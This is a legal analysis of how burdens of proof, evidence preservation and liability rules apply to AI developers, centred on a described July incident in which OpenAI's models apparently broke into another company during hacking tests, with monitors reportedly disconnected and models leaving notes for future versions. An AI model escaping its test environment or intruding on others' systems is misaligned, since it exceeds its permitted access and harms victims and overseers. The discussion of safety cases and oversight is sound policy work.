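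Anyone who alleges that the company destroyed a document to hide it has to prove that purpose, usually with circumstantial evidence. Instruction 10 forbids OpenAI from destroying relevant documents and requires it to report any loss immediately. The possible penalty is greater for the Federal Trade Commission's demands, because destroying records to obstruct a federal agency's investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

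A company that has the document but refuses to hand it over must justify the refusal with privilege or another objection. If the objection fails and the company still disobeys a judge's order to produce the document, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved. The US Supreme Court approved a harsher penalty in *Hammond Packing Co. v. Arkansas* (1909). Arkansas had sued a meat company under its antitrust law, and when the company refused to produce its officers and papers, the state court struck out its defence and ruled for the state. The Supreme Court reasoned that a company that suppresses material evidence can be presumed to have no good defence.

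### Silence about whether records exist

In 1952 a US House subcommittee investigating communist activity in Detroit ordered a man named McPhaul to produce the records of the Civil Rights Congress, believing he was the group's executive secretary. He refused, citing the Fifth Amendment, and never told the subcommittee whether he had the records. When prosecutors charged him with contempt of Congress, he argued that they had not proved the records existed or that he controlled them.

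In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold McPhaul's conviction for refusing to produce records to a congressional subcommittee. The subcommittee had a reasonable basis for believing that he could produce the records, and he had not suggested that he couldn't. Together, those facts made a prima facie case and shifted the burden to him to present "some evidence to explain or justify his refusal". He offered none. The Court thought he owed the subcommittee an explanation at the time, so that it could look for the records elsewhere.

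Justice Douglas, dissenting, objected that nobody had proved to the jury that McPhaul was connected with the group. The main evidence was a letter in the committee's files with his name and title on it, which the trial judge had not let the jury consider. Douglas thought a few simple questions at the hearing would have settled whether the connection existed. His objection is strong in a criminal case, since McPhaul went to prison partly because of a connection that prosecutors never had to prove.

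The decision shifts only the burden of coming forward with evidence, and a little evidence would have met it. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), a civil contempt case, a company president who resisted tax summonses for corporate records faced the same burden. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had to produce evidence that he could not comply, and that refusing to testify was no substitute. A judge may also reject a sworn excuse. In *Nilva v. United States* (1957), a man testified that he had tried in good faith to comply with subpoenas for corporate records, and the Court held that the trial judge was entitled to disbelieve him. Individual directors are also at risk, at least when Congress demands the records. In *United States v. Fleischman* (1950), after prosecutors had shown that an association's board could produce its records and had not, the Court did not require them to prove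 that each member had failed to do her part.

*McPhaul* would apply most directly if a congressional committee subpoenaed a developer's logs. OpenAI can't be in contempt of Alabama's subpoena until a judge orders it to comply, so it has more time to explain than McPhaul had. OpenAI would still be unwise to negotiate for months over logs it no longer has and reveal the loss only at the hearing.

### Lost data in federal lawsuits

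Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only when a party to a federal lawsuit has lost electronic information that it should have preserved because it was in a lawsuit or expected one. OpenAI probably had this duty to preserve records of the July intrusion from the day it learned that its models had broken into another company, and had it by 4 August at the latest, when 15 attorneys general told it to preserve them. According to the committee that drafted the rule, a separate legal duty to keep a record does not by itself prove a duty to keep it for a lawsuit.

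The party must also have lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. A company that suspends automatic deletion and tells the right staff to keep their messages has usually done enough, even if a server then fails. Information does not count as lost if the parties can replace it. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July weekend might replace some of OpenAI's command logs, but it could not replace the alerts that OpenAI's monitors raised.

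If all this is true and the loss prejudices the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge might make the company pay for a further search, or let the opponent tell the jury about the loss. The rule leaves the judge to decide which side must show prejudice, because a party that never saw the data can hardly describe what was in it.

Before drawing an adverse inference, the judge must find that the party lost the information on purpose, to stop its opponent from using it in the lawsuit. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case against that party. Even gross negligence isn't enough, although some federal courts, including New York's, allowed the inference for negligence before the rule changed in 2015. The accuser ordinarily has to prove intent. The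 Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that a preponderance of the evidence is enough, though some trial judges elsewhere have required clear and convincing evidence.

A calculation with invented figures shows why intent matters. Suppose that 30 per cent of a developer's test reports are damaging. If staff delete 20 per cent of the damaging reports by hand but only 2 per cent of the others, a report deleted by hand has an 81 per cent chance of having been damaging. If a server instead deletes every report after 90 days, a missing report still has a 30 per cent chance of having been damaging, so the deletion is not evidence of what the report contained.

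Companies can set up routine deletion to remove unfavourable evidence, though, and judges look at who chose the settings and when. Google had a duty to preserve evidence, but it let employees decide whether to save internal chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. In *Epic Games v. Google* (2023), Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of litigation, and he told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic.

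State courts have their own rules. California juries, which may hear the families' lawsuits against OpenAI, can infer that evidence was unfavorable to a party that wilfully suppressed it. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes among shareholders, can draw the same inference if the party was reckless. In *Goldstein v. Denner* (2024), a lawsuit over the sale of a drug company, a Delaware judge responded to lost text messages by raising the defendants' burden of proof from a preponderance to clear and convincing evidence. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages* describes another Delaware case, in which a controlling shareholder and senior officers communicated on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, despite two notices to preserve their messages. The plaintiffs said the shareholder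 and officers changed the deletion settings several times, often around key events in a merger.

### OpenAI's motion against X and xAI

OpenAI has itself accused a rival of destroying evidence. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI are suing it in Texas over the deal that put ChatGPT on Apple's iPhones. On 2 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) told the court that xAI was engaged in "systematic and intentional destruction" of relevant documents, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reported the accusation the same day. By then, the only internal documents X and xAI had produced were a handful of corporate policies.

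OpenAI relied mainly on a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He stated that senior staff discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, that Musk set their messages to disappear within a week, and that more sensitive messages disappeared sooner. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve anything, although Musk and xAI were already suing OpenAI in another case. He now works for OpenAI, which gives X and xAI a reason to question his account. But in 2022, a Delaware judge in Twitter's lawsuit against Musk concluded that people on Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete.

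OpenAI had also asked X and xAI to admit that their executives used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the lawsuit. The companies denied it on the ground that they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI answered that messages designed to vanish would be hard to find, and that a party claiming not to know must first make reasonable inquiries.

OpenAI asked the court to treat the admissions as made, to order Musk's companies to stop using disappearing messages for business and certify that they had stopped, and to appoint a neutral forensic inspector. It did not ask for an immediate adverse inference, but the court could choose a penalty after these steps, up to dismissing the lawsuit.

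OpenAI's evidence of intent is fairly strong if the former executive is right about the settings. Its case is weaker on when the duty to preserve began. OpenAI chose 10 June 2024, the day Apple announced the deal and Musk attacked it online. Musk threatened that day to ban Apple devices from his companies, but that does not show that he planned to sue. He publicly promised legal action only in August 2025, after the executive had left. Still, plaintiffs usually decide to sue some time before announcing it, and X and xAI filed their complaint two weeks after Musk's promise.

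No ruling on the February motion appears to be public. In May, in a later dispute, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas granted OpenAI's request that X and xAI search Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX. He also gave the companies until 3 June to finish producing text messages and messages from XChat, X's own messaging service. District Judge Mark Pittman upheld the order on Musk's accounts, according to 9to5Mac. Some XChat messages evidently survived, and Musk's emails may replace some of what was lost, so OpenAI might find it harder to prove that any evidence is irretrievably gone. But if those emails refer to Signal conversations that nobody can now find, they would support OpenAI's accusation.

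A jury may never consider the dispute about deleted messages. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Apple left the case in September after a confidential settlement and that OpenAI has asked Pittman to rule in its favour without a trial. If he declines, the trial will start on 15 March 2027. He has told the parties to expect three or four days at most, which would leave little time for that dispute.

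Opponents may use OpenAI's own arguments against it. If one executive's hostile posts about a deal can create a duty to preserve evidence, OpenAI's public admission that its models had broken into another company certainly can. If any chats about the July test disappeared after that admission, the loss would expose OpenAI to a similar motion.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to make withholding evidence much riskier in product liability lawsuits. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product even when customers use it over the internet. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be of little use under the directive. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data.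 Companies cannot claim, so the directive would not help Hugging Face. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

Article 9 requires a claimant to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. On request, the court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. A defendant that shows it needs evidence from the claimant can obtain it in a similar way.

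Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds several presumptions. If the defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also do so if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

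Under Article 10 of the EU Product Liability Directive, a court will presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, whatever the reason. Under US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can presume that lost data was unfavourable only with proof that the party who lost it intended to deprive the other side of it.

Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures states have notified. Delay can seriously hurt claimants, because a directive does not bind private companies until national law implements it. Judges in a late state must interpret existing national law in line with the directive, but only as far as the wording of that law allows. The 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, puts the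 whole burden of proof on the injured person and has no disclosure rule.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. If a developer disobeyed an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed that the developer had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims still follow each country's own rules of proof.

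### A chatbot maker without test records

Suppose a company launches a chatbot in Germany in March 2027, after German law has implemented the directive. A user who developed delusions over several weeks shows the court his doctor's report and transcripts in which the chatbot agreed with him. His claim is plausible, so he asks for the company's tests of how the model responds to delusional users. If the company doesn't produce them, the result depends on the reason.

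| The company's position | Does it trigger the non-disclosure presumption? | What the user can otherwise try |
|---|---|---|
| It has the results and ignores the order | Yes | Not needed |
| It deleted them on schedule before the claim | Probably not | The presumption for excessive difficulty |
| It deleted them to defeat the claim | Arguably | German rules on destroyed documents |
| It never ran the tests | No | The presumption for excessive difficulty |

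Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so read literally, it excludes both deleted records and records that never existed. A court might read it more broadly when the company destroyed the records on purpose, because otherwise destroying a file would be safer for the company than withholding it. If a party destroys a document to keep it from its opponent, German procedural law already allows the court to accept the opponent's account of what it contained.

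If the company never tested its product, the user can't win on that alone, since liability under the directive depends on the product rather than the care its maker took. But the transcripts may show that a defect is likely, and he could argue that without any tests the workings of a language model are excessively difficult to prove. Under the directive's preamble, a claimant should not have to explain an AI system's technical characteristics to make this argument.

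The company can rebut a presumed defect by testing the chatbot now, if it kept a copy of the version the user had. New tests could be better evidence than the missing results, because the question is how safe the product was, not what staff knew about it.

The effect of the presumption depends on the standard of proof, which national law sets. Suppose that, after hearing all the evidence, the judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the chatbot was not defective. In Ireland, where civil courts decide on what is more likely than not, the company rebuts the presumption. In Germany, a judge ordinarily has to be practically certain, so the company fails to rebut the presumption and the user wins, even though the judge thinks the chatbot was probably not defective. Without the presumption, the user would have lost in both countries.

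### Whether the developer should bear the burden because it holds the evidence

Many people would go further than the directive and make the developer prove from the outset that it tested its models properly, usually because the developer holds the evidence. That is mostly true, but it depends on the evidence. Only OpenAI has its monitoring alerts and staff warnings from July, while Hugging Face has its own server records, users have their transcripts, and METR has its notes. So the argument supports a different rule for internal warnings than for what a chatbot told a customer.

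It also assumes that the party with the evidence should bear the burden. Justice Cardozo's classic formulation, which Douglas quoted in his *McPhaul* dissent, refers to a "manifest disparity in convenience of proof and opportunity for knowledge". But courts have never treated that disparity as decisive. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of a disabled boy argued that his school district should have to justify its plan for his education because it knew more than they did. The Supreme Court agreed that schools have an advantage but left the burden on the parents, partly because Congress had already required schools to share their records.

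Whether a developer should bear the burden of proof depends on how well disclosure works. An attorney general with a subpoena, experts and time can remove most of the developer's advantage. A family usually can't, even after a judge grants its motion to compel, because it may receive a million log entries and have no one who can read them. It therefore makes sense that the directive requires the developer to disclose first, then applies the presumptions if it doesn't or if the evidence is still too hard to use.

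A developer's control of the evidence justifies only a burden of producing it, because a company that holds the records can easily put them before the court. It does not justify ruling against the company when the records are complete and the judge still can't decide. Making developers bear that risk needs another reason, such as the view that wrongly clearing a model would do more harm than wrongly condemning one. That may be a good reason for a model with strong hacking abilities, but it does not depend on who holds the records.

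One objection to penalising gaps in a company's records is that it punishes firms that document more. A company that writes a thousand test reports will eventually lose some, while one that writes none has nothing to lose or disclose. The table above shows that the directive has this weakness. This objection differs from the complaint that disclosure discourages candid writing, because the careful company suffers even if its staff write frankly.

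Under German medical law, if a doctor's file does not record a measure that good practice required the doctor to record, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. The presumption depends on a defined duty to keep that record, so doctors take on no extra risk by keeping extra notes and cannot avoid the presumption by keeping none. A similar rule for AI would need a list of the tests and approvals that every developer must document. The technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires comes closest to such a list. The California and New York laws would be a much poorer basis for the rule.

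The other objection is that developers can't reconstruct some records. A language model's output is partly random, so running the July test again would produce a different log. The websites the model reached may have changed, and the company may have deleted that version of the model. This is a good excuse for records that were lost before anyone had reason to keep them, and Rule 37(e) already allows for it, but it is a poor excuse for losing records of a known incident. The harder a log is to recreate, the more reason a developer has to save it, along with the model, on the day it discovers a problem.

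## Evidence a developer can offer and the standards it must meet

A developer that has handed over its records must still convince the authority that nothing is missing. If it also wants to rely on the records, for instance to prove that it tested a model properly, it must meet rules of evidence that hardly matter while an investigator is only collecting documents.

### Swearing that a production is complete

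The Alabama Attorney General's Office attached an affidavit of compliance to its subpoena to OpenAI. The person who compiled OpenAI's answers must sign it before a notary, swearing that they personally supervised the work, that the search was "diligent, complete, and comprehensive", that the answers aren't misleading and that the documents are genuine. The signer must also list everyone who prepared the response and everyone who could testify about it, so Alabama would know whom to question if something looked wrong.

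An honest signer could not swear to everything in the affidavit. He vouches for the completeness of the answers only "to the best of my knowledge and belief", but he swears without that qualification that nobody has concealed or altered any document in the company's control, which nobody can know about a company of OpenAI's size. The affidavit would be false if the two sides had agreed on a smaller search, such as the logs for a few days around the July intrusion, because he has to swear that he followed the subpoena's definitions in full. He should write any such agreement into the affidavit and limit the broadest statements to what he learned from reasonable inquiries.

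Perjury generally requires a statement the witness knows is false, so an honest mistake is not a crime. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of a film producer who had dodged a question about his Swiss bank accounts with a true but misleading answer. Alabama's form leaves less room for that defence, because the signer swears that the answers are "in no way misleading". The FTC requires a similar sworn certificate with documents produced under a civil investigative demand (CID). Knowingly lying to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison.

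Carelessness is a more likely problem than perjury. Suppose an engineer swears that OpenAI has produced every record of its models' unauthorised access to other systems, and another company then publishes logs of an incident he missed. He probably hasn't committed perjury, but Alabama has a good reason to question him under oath, and a judge may stop trusting the company's other declarations, including its cost estimates. A description of the systems staff searched, the terms they used and what they couldn't recover would be better evidence of a complete search than the form's general assurances.

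### When company records count as evidence

An affidavit that a document is genuine does not prove that its contents are true. If OpenAI offered an engineer's written notes to prove what happened in a test, the hearsay rule would ordinarily exclude them. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records, and most states have a similar rule. The company must show that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. It must also show that it kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A records custodian can testify to this or certify it in writing.

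The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. The older text, which GovInfo (2011) reproduces, did not specify who had to show this, and courts disagreed. A 2014 amendment put the burden on the opponent, as the current text on Counsel Stack shows. If OpenAI offered its engineers' routine shift notes, a state seeking to exclude them would have to give the judge a reason to distrust them.

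The hearsay rule usually doesn't apply to automatic logs, because hearsay must be a statement by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a location marker placed by Google Earth was not hearsay, since the program had generated it. By the same reasoning, the rule wouldn't exclude the notes that OpenAI's models apparently left for future versions of themselves, although a judge might doubt that a model's account of its own actions is accurate.

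A party that offers a log must still prove that the log is authentic. Since 2017, the party has been able to do this with a certificate instead of a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copied data, which the person normally certifies by comparing the hash values of the copy and the original. A hash value is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. The party must give its opponent notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

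Alabama asked for MD5 hash values of the files OpenAI produces. Researchers have known for two decades how to construct two different files with the same MD5 value, so a company worried about accusations of tampering should record a stronger hash too. Even then, a match proves only that the copy equals the original, not that the original was complete.

### Incident reports after *Palmer v. Hoffman*

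A report written after an accident is much harder to use as a business record. In 1940 a train hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts. Two days later the engineer described the accident to a railroad official and a state official. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered his statement in its defence. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude it. Justice Douglas accepted that managers might learn something from an accident report, but thought it unlike the payrolls and bills that a business routinely keeps. If such reports qualified, a company could make its own version of every accident admissible by setting up a system to record it.

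The Second Circuit's *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), the ruling the railroad had appealed, relied more on the engineer's motive to misrepresent what happened. The judges cited the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who thought that the party offering a record did not have to prove that there was no such motive, but that a judge should exclude the record if a fairly strong motive appeared. The modern rule works much the same way.

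Courts have since admitted many accident reports. *Evidence-Hearsay-Admissibility of Accident Reports Under the Federal Business Records Act* discusses an appeal over a seaman who slipped on a walkway. His superior had written a report because the seaman needed one to claim compensation, and two of the appeal judges, for different reasons, thought the trial judge should have admitted it. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), the Second Circuit accepted a railroad's accident reports because the people who wrote them had not been involved in the accident and could not have been sued over it.

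Suppose OpenAI wants to prove that its security team spotted the July intrusion before Hugging Face raised the alarm, and offers an internal report written in August. Alabama would point out that fifteen attorneys general had already threatened action and that some of the report's authors had run the test. OpenAI would also find it hard to call the report routine if it had rarely written one before. A judge might well exclude it. An entry that an on-call engineer typed that night, in a log the team always kept, would have a much better chance of being admitted.

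To protect its own report as work product, OpenAI has to show that it wrote the report because it expected litigation, which comes close to conceding that *Palmer* applies. A report by the outside security firm CrowdStrike raises fewer doubts about motive, but it would contain expert opinions, so OpenAI would normally have to call the investigators as witnesses. Alabama wouldn't face the hearsay problem if it offered the same reports against OpenAI.

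### Logs from a faulty monitor

A log is weaker evidence if the monitoring system that produced it was not working as intended. In their August letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), the fifteen attorneys general quoted a news report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier OpenAI tests. A log from such a test may still prove the events it recorded, especially if another company's logs match it, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing else happened.

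Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of leaving its test environment, and that a working monitor raises an alert in 90 per cent of the cases where the model leaves and never raises a false one. If the monitor works throughout the test and raises no alert, the chance that the model left falls to about 1.1 per cent. If the monitor was off for a random half of the test, the absence of an alert reduces the chance only to about 5.8 per cent. If it was off throughout, the chance is still 10 per cent.

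Rule 803(7) applies the same logic to business records. A party may use the absence of an entry to prove that an event did not happen, but only if it regularly recorded events of that kind and the opponent does not show a reason to distrust the record. An engineer who knows that a monitor failed can't truthfully certify under Rule 902(13) that it produced accurate results for the whole test, but he can certify the hours when it worked and explain the gap. Judges often admit imperfect logs on those terms and let the jury decide how much they prove. A state that offers the same log to show that the monitor was off needs it to be accurate only on that point.

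### The proposed rule on AI-generated evidence

Existing rules suit logs better than analysis by AI. Suppose a developer has a model review 10,000 test runs and offers the model's conclusion that none contains an escape. If a human expert had reached that conclusion, Rule 702 would require the developer to show that the expert more likely than not relied on sufficient facts, used reliable methods and applied them reliably. Without a human expert, the developer might argue that it has to show only that its system produces accurate results.

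The federal courts' evidence committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, except the output of simple scientific instruments. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the draft. The committee took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026, but decided in May not to advance the rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee planned a conference on the draft for the autumn, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), while the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant.

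The association may be right that a judge can already demand proof of reliability. A developer should expect that demand regardless, and the obvious way to meet it is to have people check a random sample of the model's judgments and report how often the model was wrong.

### A reasonable basis for safety claims

When a dispute is about what a developer told the public, its records matter as evidence of the support it had at the time. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before it makes the claim. The agency announced the rule in *Pfizer* (1972), a case about a sunburn remedy. Under its 1984 policy statement, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount that experts in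 the field think reasonable. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, such as "independent tests show", must have at least that much.

The burden is divided between the company and the FTC. In *FTC v. QT, Inc.* (2006), a case about a bracelet sold as a pain remedy, a federal judge in Chicago held that the company had to establish what evidence it had relied on, and the FTC then had to prove that the evidence was inadequate. The FTC can also, more simply, prove that the claim was false. In 2025 it settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The agency said independent testing had found the detector 53 per cent accurate on general text.

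Suppose a developer writes in a system card that it tests hacking ability in an environment with no internet access. The FTC presumes that safety claims matter to customers. The developer would have to produce the evidence it had when it published the claim, such as the environment's design and the results of attempts to break out of it. Tests run a month later would help little. If a model later escaped, the claim would be false on that occasion, but the escape would not prove that the developer had lacked a reasonable basis for it. A staff email from before publication, warning that nobody had checked the environment, would be much stronger evidence of that. A statement such as "we take safety seriously" is too vague to need substantiation.

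The hard part is deciding what evidence experts would require. Drug researchers agree on what a clinical trial looks like, but AI researchers have no comparable standard for showing that a test environment is secure. That uncertainty helps developers because the FTC has to prove that their evidence is inadequate. But a false claim about a model that can hack other companies would be serious, which favors the FTC.

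Florida claims that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) finds the same theory in the October suits by eight states. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. California's attorney general can require an advertiser to provide the facts behind certain claims, but a private plaintiff there must prove the claim was false or misleading.

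### Presumptions and defences a developer can earn

Some laws reward a developer for following a recognised standard or for finding its own mistakes. The EU's AI Act offers the strongest reward, a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a developer that follows a harmonised standard complies with the duties the standard covers. A European standards body writes harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and none appears to exist yet for general-purpose models.

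Until a harmonised standard is published under the EU AI Act, developers may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Following the code carries less weight than a presumption of compliance, although the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2025 code, and Meta declined. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

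The code could also count against a company that signed it. Signatories promise to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Commission showed that OpenAI knew of its models' part in an intrusion for more than five days without reporting it, OpenAI could hardly cite the code in its defence.

The Texas AI law presumes that a company used reasonable care, and the state attorney general has to rebut this. The law also protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing or feedback from someone else. An internal review also counts if the defendant substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. The argument over whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion first would matter little in Texas, because a complaint from the victim counts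 as feedback. OpenAI would probably not need the defence, because the law mostly forbids building AI with the intent to cause listed harms, and the attorney general can't collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

Florida's consumer law, in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023), protects honest errors more narrowly. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

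| Protection | What the developer must show | How an opponent can answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | It followed a standard that covers the duty | It departed from the standard, or the standard leaves the duty out |
| EU code of practice | It kept the commitments it signed | Its own records show that it broke them |
| Texas defence | It found the violation by one of the listed routes | It already knew, or did not substantially follow the framework it relies on |
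| Florida honest error | The error happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it | Staff had warned that the procedures didn't work |
| California good faith | It believed the statement, with reasonable grounds | Test results it already had contradicted the statement |

A successful Florida defence limits the money the state can recover to the company's unjust gains, but the court could still order the company to change its conduct.

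Colorado's 2024 AI act would have presumed that a developer had used reasonable care against discrimination if it met the act's requirements. A developer that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised risk framework would also have had a defence, which it had to prove. Colorado's legislature replaced the act in 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law on automated decisions in areas such as jobs and loans, which starts in January 2027. The replacement drops the general duty of care, so there is no longer a presumption that a developer met it. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected and documentation for businesses that use the tools. A developer would defend itself with that documentation, and the attorney general would respond with evidence that the developer had left out a known limitation.

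### Proving safety in advance

These protections all apply after someone has accused the developer. Some researchers and regulators want developers to prove safety beforehand with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For AI, Joshua Clymer and others proposed in 2024 that a developer could argue, among other things, that a model can't cause a catastrophe or that controls would stop it if it tried. The EU code already requires signatories to justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable.

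A safety-case rule shifts the burden of persuasion to the developer, so if the evidence is too weak to decide either way, the developer cannot go ahead. The law already does this for new drugs and nuclear plants, because a regulator that had to prove danger first might only be able to do so after people were hurt.

Critics doubt that the documents prove much, because the company seeking permission writes the argument and can start from the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and fourteen people died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because it relied on the assumption that a plane with a long service record was safe. AI developers have a shorter record to learn from. A large company can also pay for the paperwork more easily than a small one.

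If a company has run 300 similar tests without a model escaping, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true escape rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, 5,000 tests a year would produce about 50 escapes. To show a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 tests without an escape. These calculations hold only if new models behave like old ones, which is doubtful when each is better at hacking than the last.

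A safety case therefore seems more workable for a narrow claim than for a broad one. An outside engineer can try to break the claim that a test environment will contain a particular model, because it concerns specific networks, credentials and monitors. The claim that a model is safe to release covers millions of uses that nobody can list. A legislature that wanted to experiment with safety cases could reasonably start with tests in which a developer reduces a model's safeguards. A developer that wrote a safety case voluntarily would have a good record of its reasonable basis for later public claims, but a plaintiff could also use the document to show which doubts the developer had overlooked or accepted.

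### The letter from fifteen attorneys general

In their August letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to immediately stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to pursue advanced hacking. They wrote that the tests posed an imminent risk of serious harm "unless and until" OpenAI showed that it could run them responsibly and keep them under control. That would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but they did not say what evidence would satisfy them or who would judge it.

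The request has no legal force of its own. The attorneys general cited no power to halt a company's research and attached no penalty. If one of them asked a court to stop the tests, the state would have to prove its case, and OpenAI would not have to prove the tests were safe.

The letter may still matter as evidence. If a model escaped from a similar test in September, OpenAI could not plausibly argue that nobody had warned it. That would help a state prove knowledge, which Alabama must do to get civil penalties. The state would still have to prove that the escape, or something OpenAI told the public about its tests, broke the consumer law.

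The request also has a practical weakness, because developers use tests of hacking ability to learn whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to assessing such abilities, and a company that stopped all of these tests could release a model without knowing what it could do. The attorneys general would have had a stronger position if they had asked OpenAI to pause only the tests run with reduced safeguards until an outside engineer had checked the environment.

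### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida asked a court for something similar. In September, a federal judge sent the state's lawsuit against OpenAI back to state court because she lacked jurisdiction over consumer claims under state law, even those based on a breach of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion for a temporary injunction in Highlands County. He wants to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The motion also targets ChatGPT's use of first-person language (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

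The motion binds no one unless the judge grants it. It was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

Florida has the burden of proof, but a lighter one than most parties seeking an injunction. Under *Storer Communications, Inc. v. State, Dept. of Legal Affairs*, a party must ordinarily establish irreparable harm, a clear legal right, the lack of another adequate remedy, and a public interest in the order. In *E-Racer Tech, LLC v. Office Of The Attorney General* (2016), the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal held that under the state's consumer law, the attorney general only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning the case. In a later ruling against a mortgage-rescue business, the same court added that he need not show that anyone has suffered actual harm, only that the practice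 is likely to deceive a reasonable consumer. The Highlands County judge has to follow these rulings unless the appeals court for that county has decided otherwise.

That standard suits the request about safety claims. If Florida shows that OpenAI promised more than its tests supported, the state might well win an order barring OpenAI from repeating the promise. The request to stop development is much harder to justify, since training a model that nobody can use deceives no consumer. Florida would have to argue that the development itself is unfair, or that OpenAI is likely to mislead the public about the next model too. The statute lets a court place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities. But an injunction takes effect "throughout the state" unless the judge orders otherwise, and a ban on training in other states would invite a constitutional challenge.

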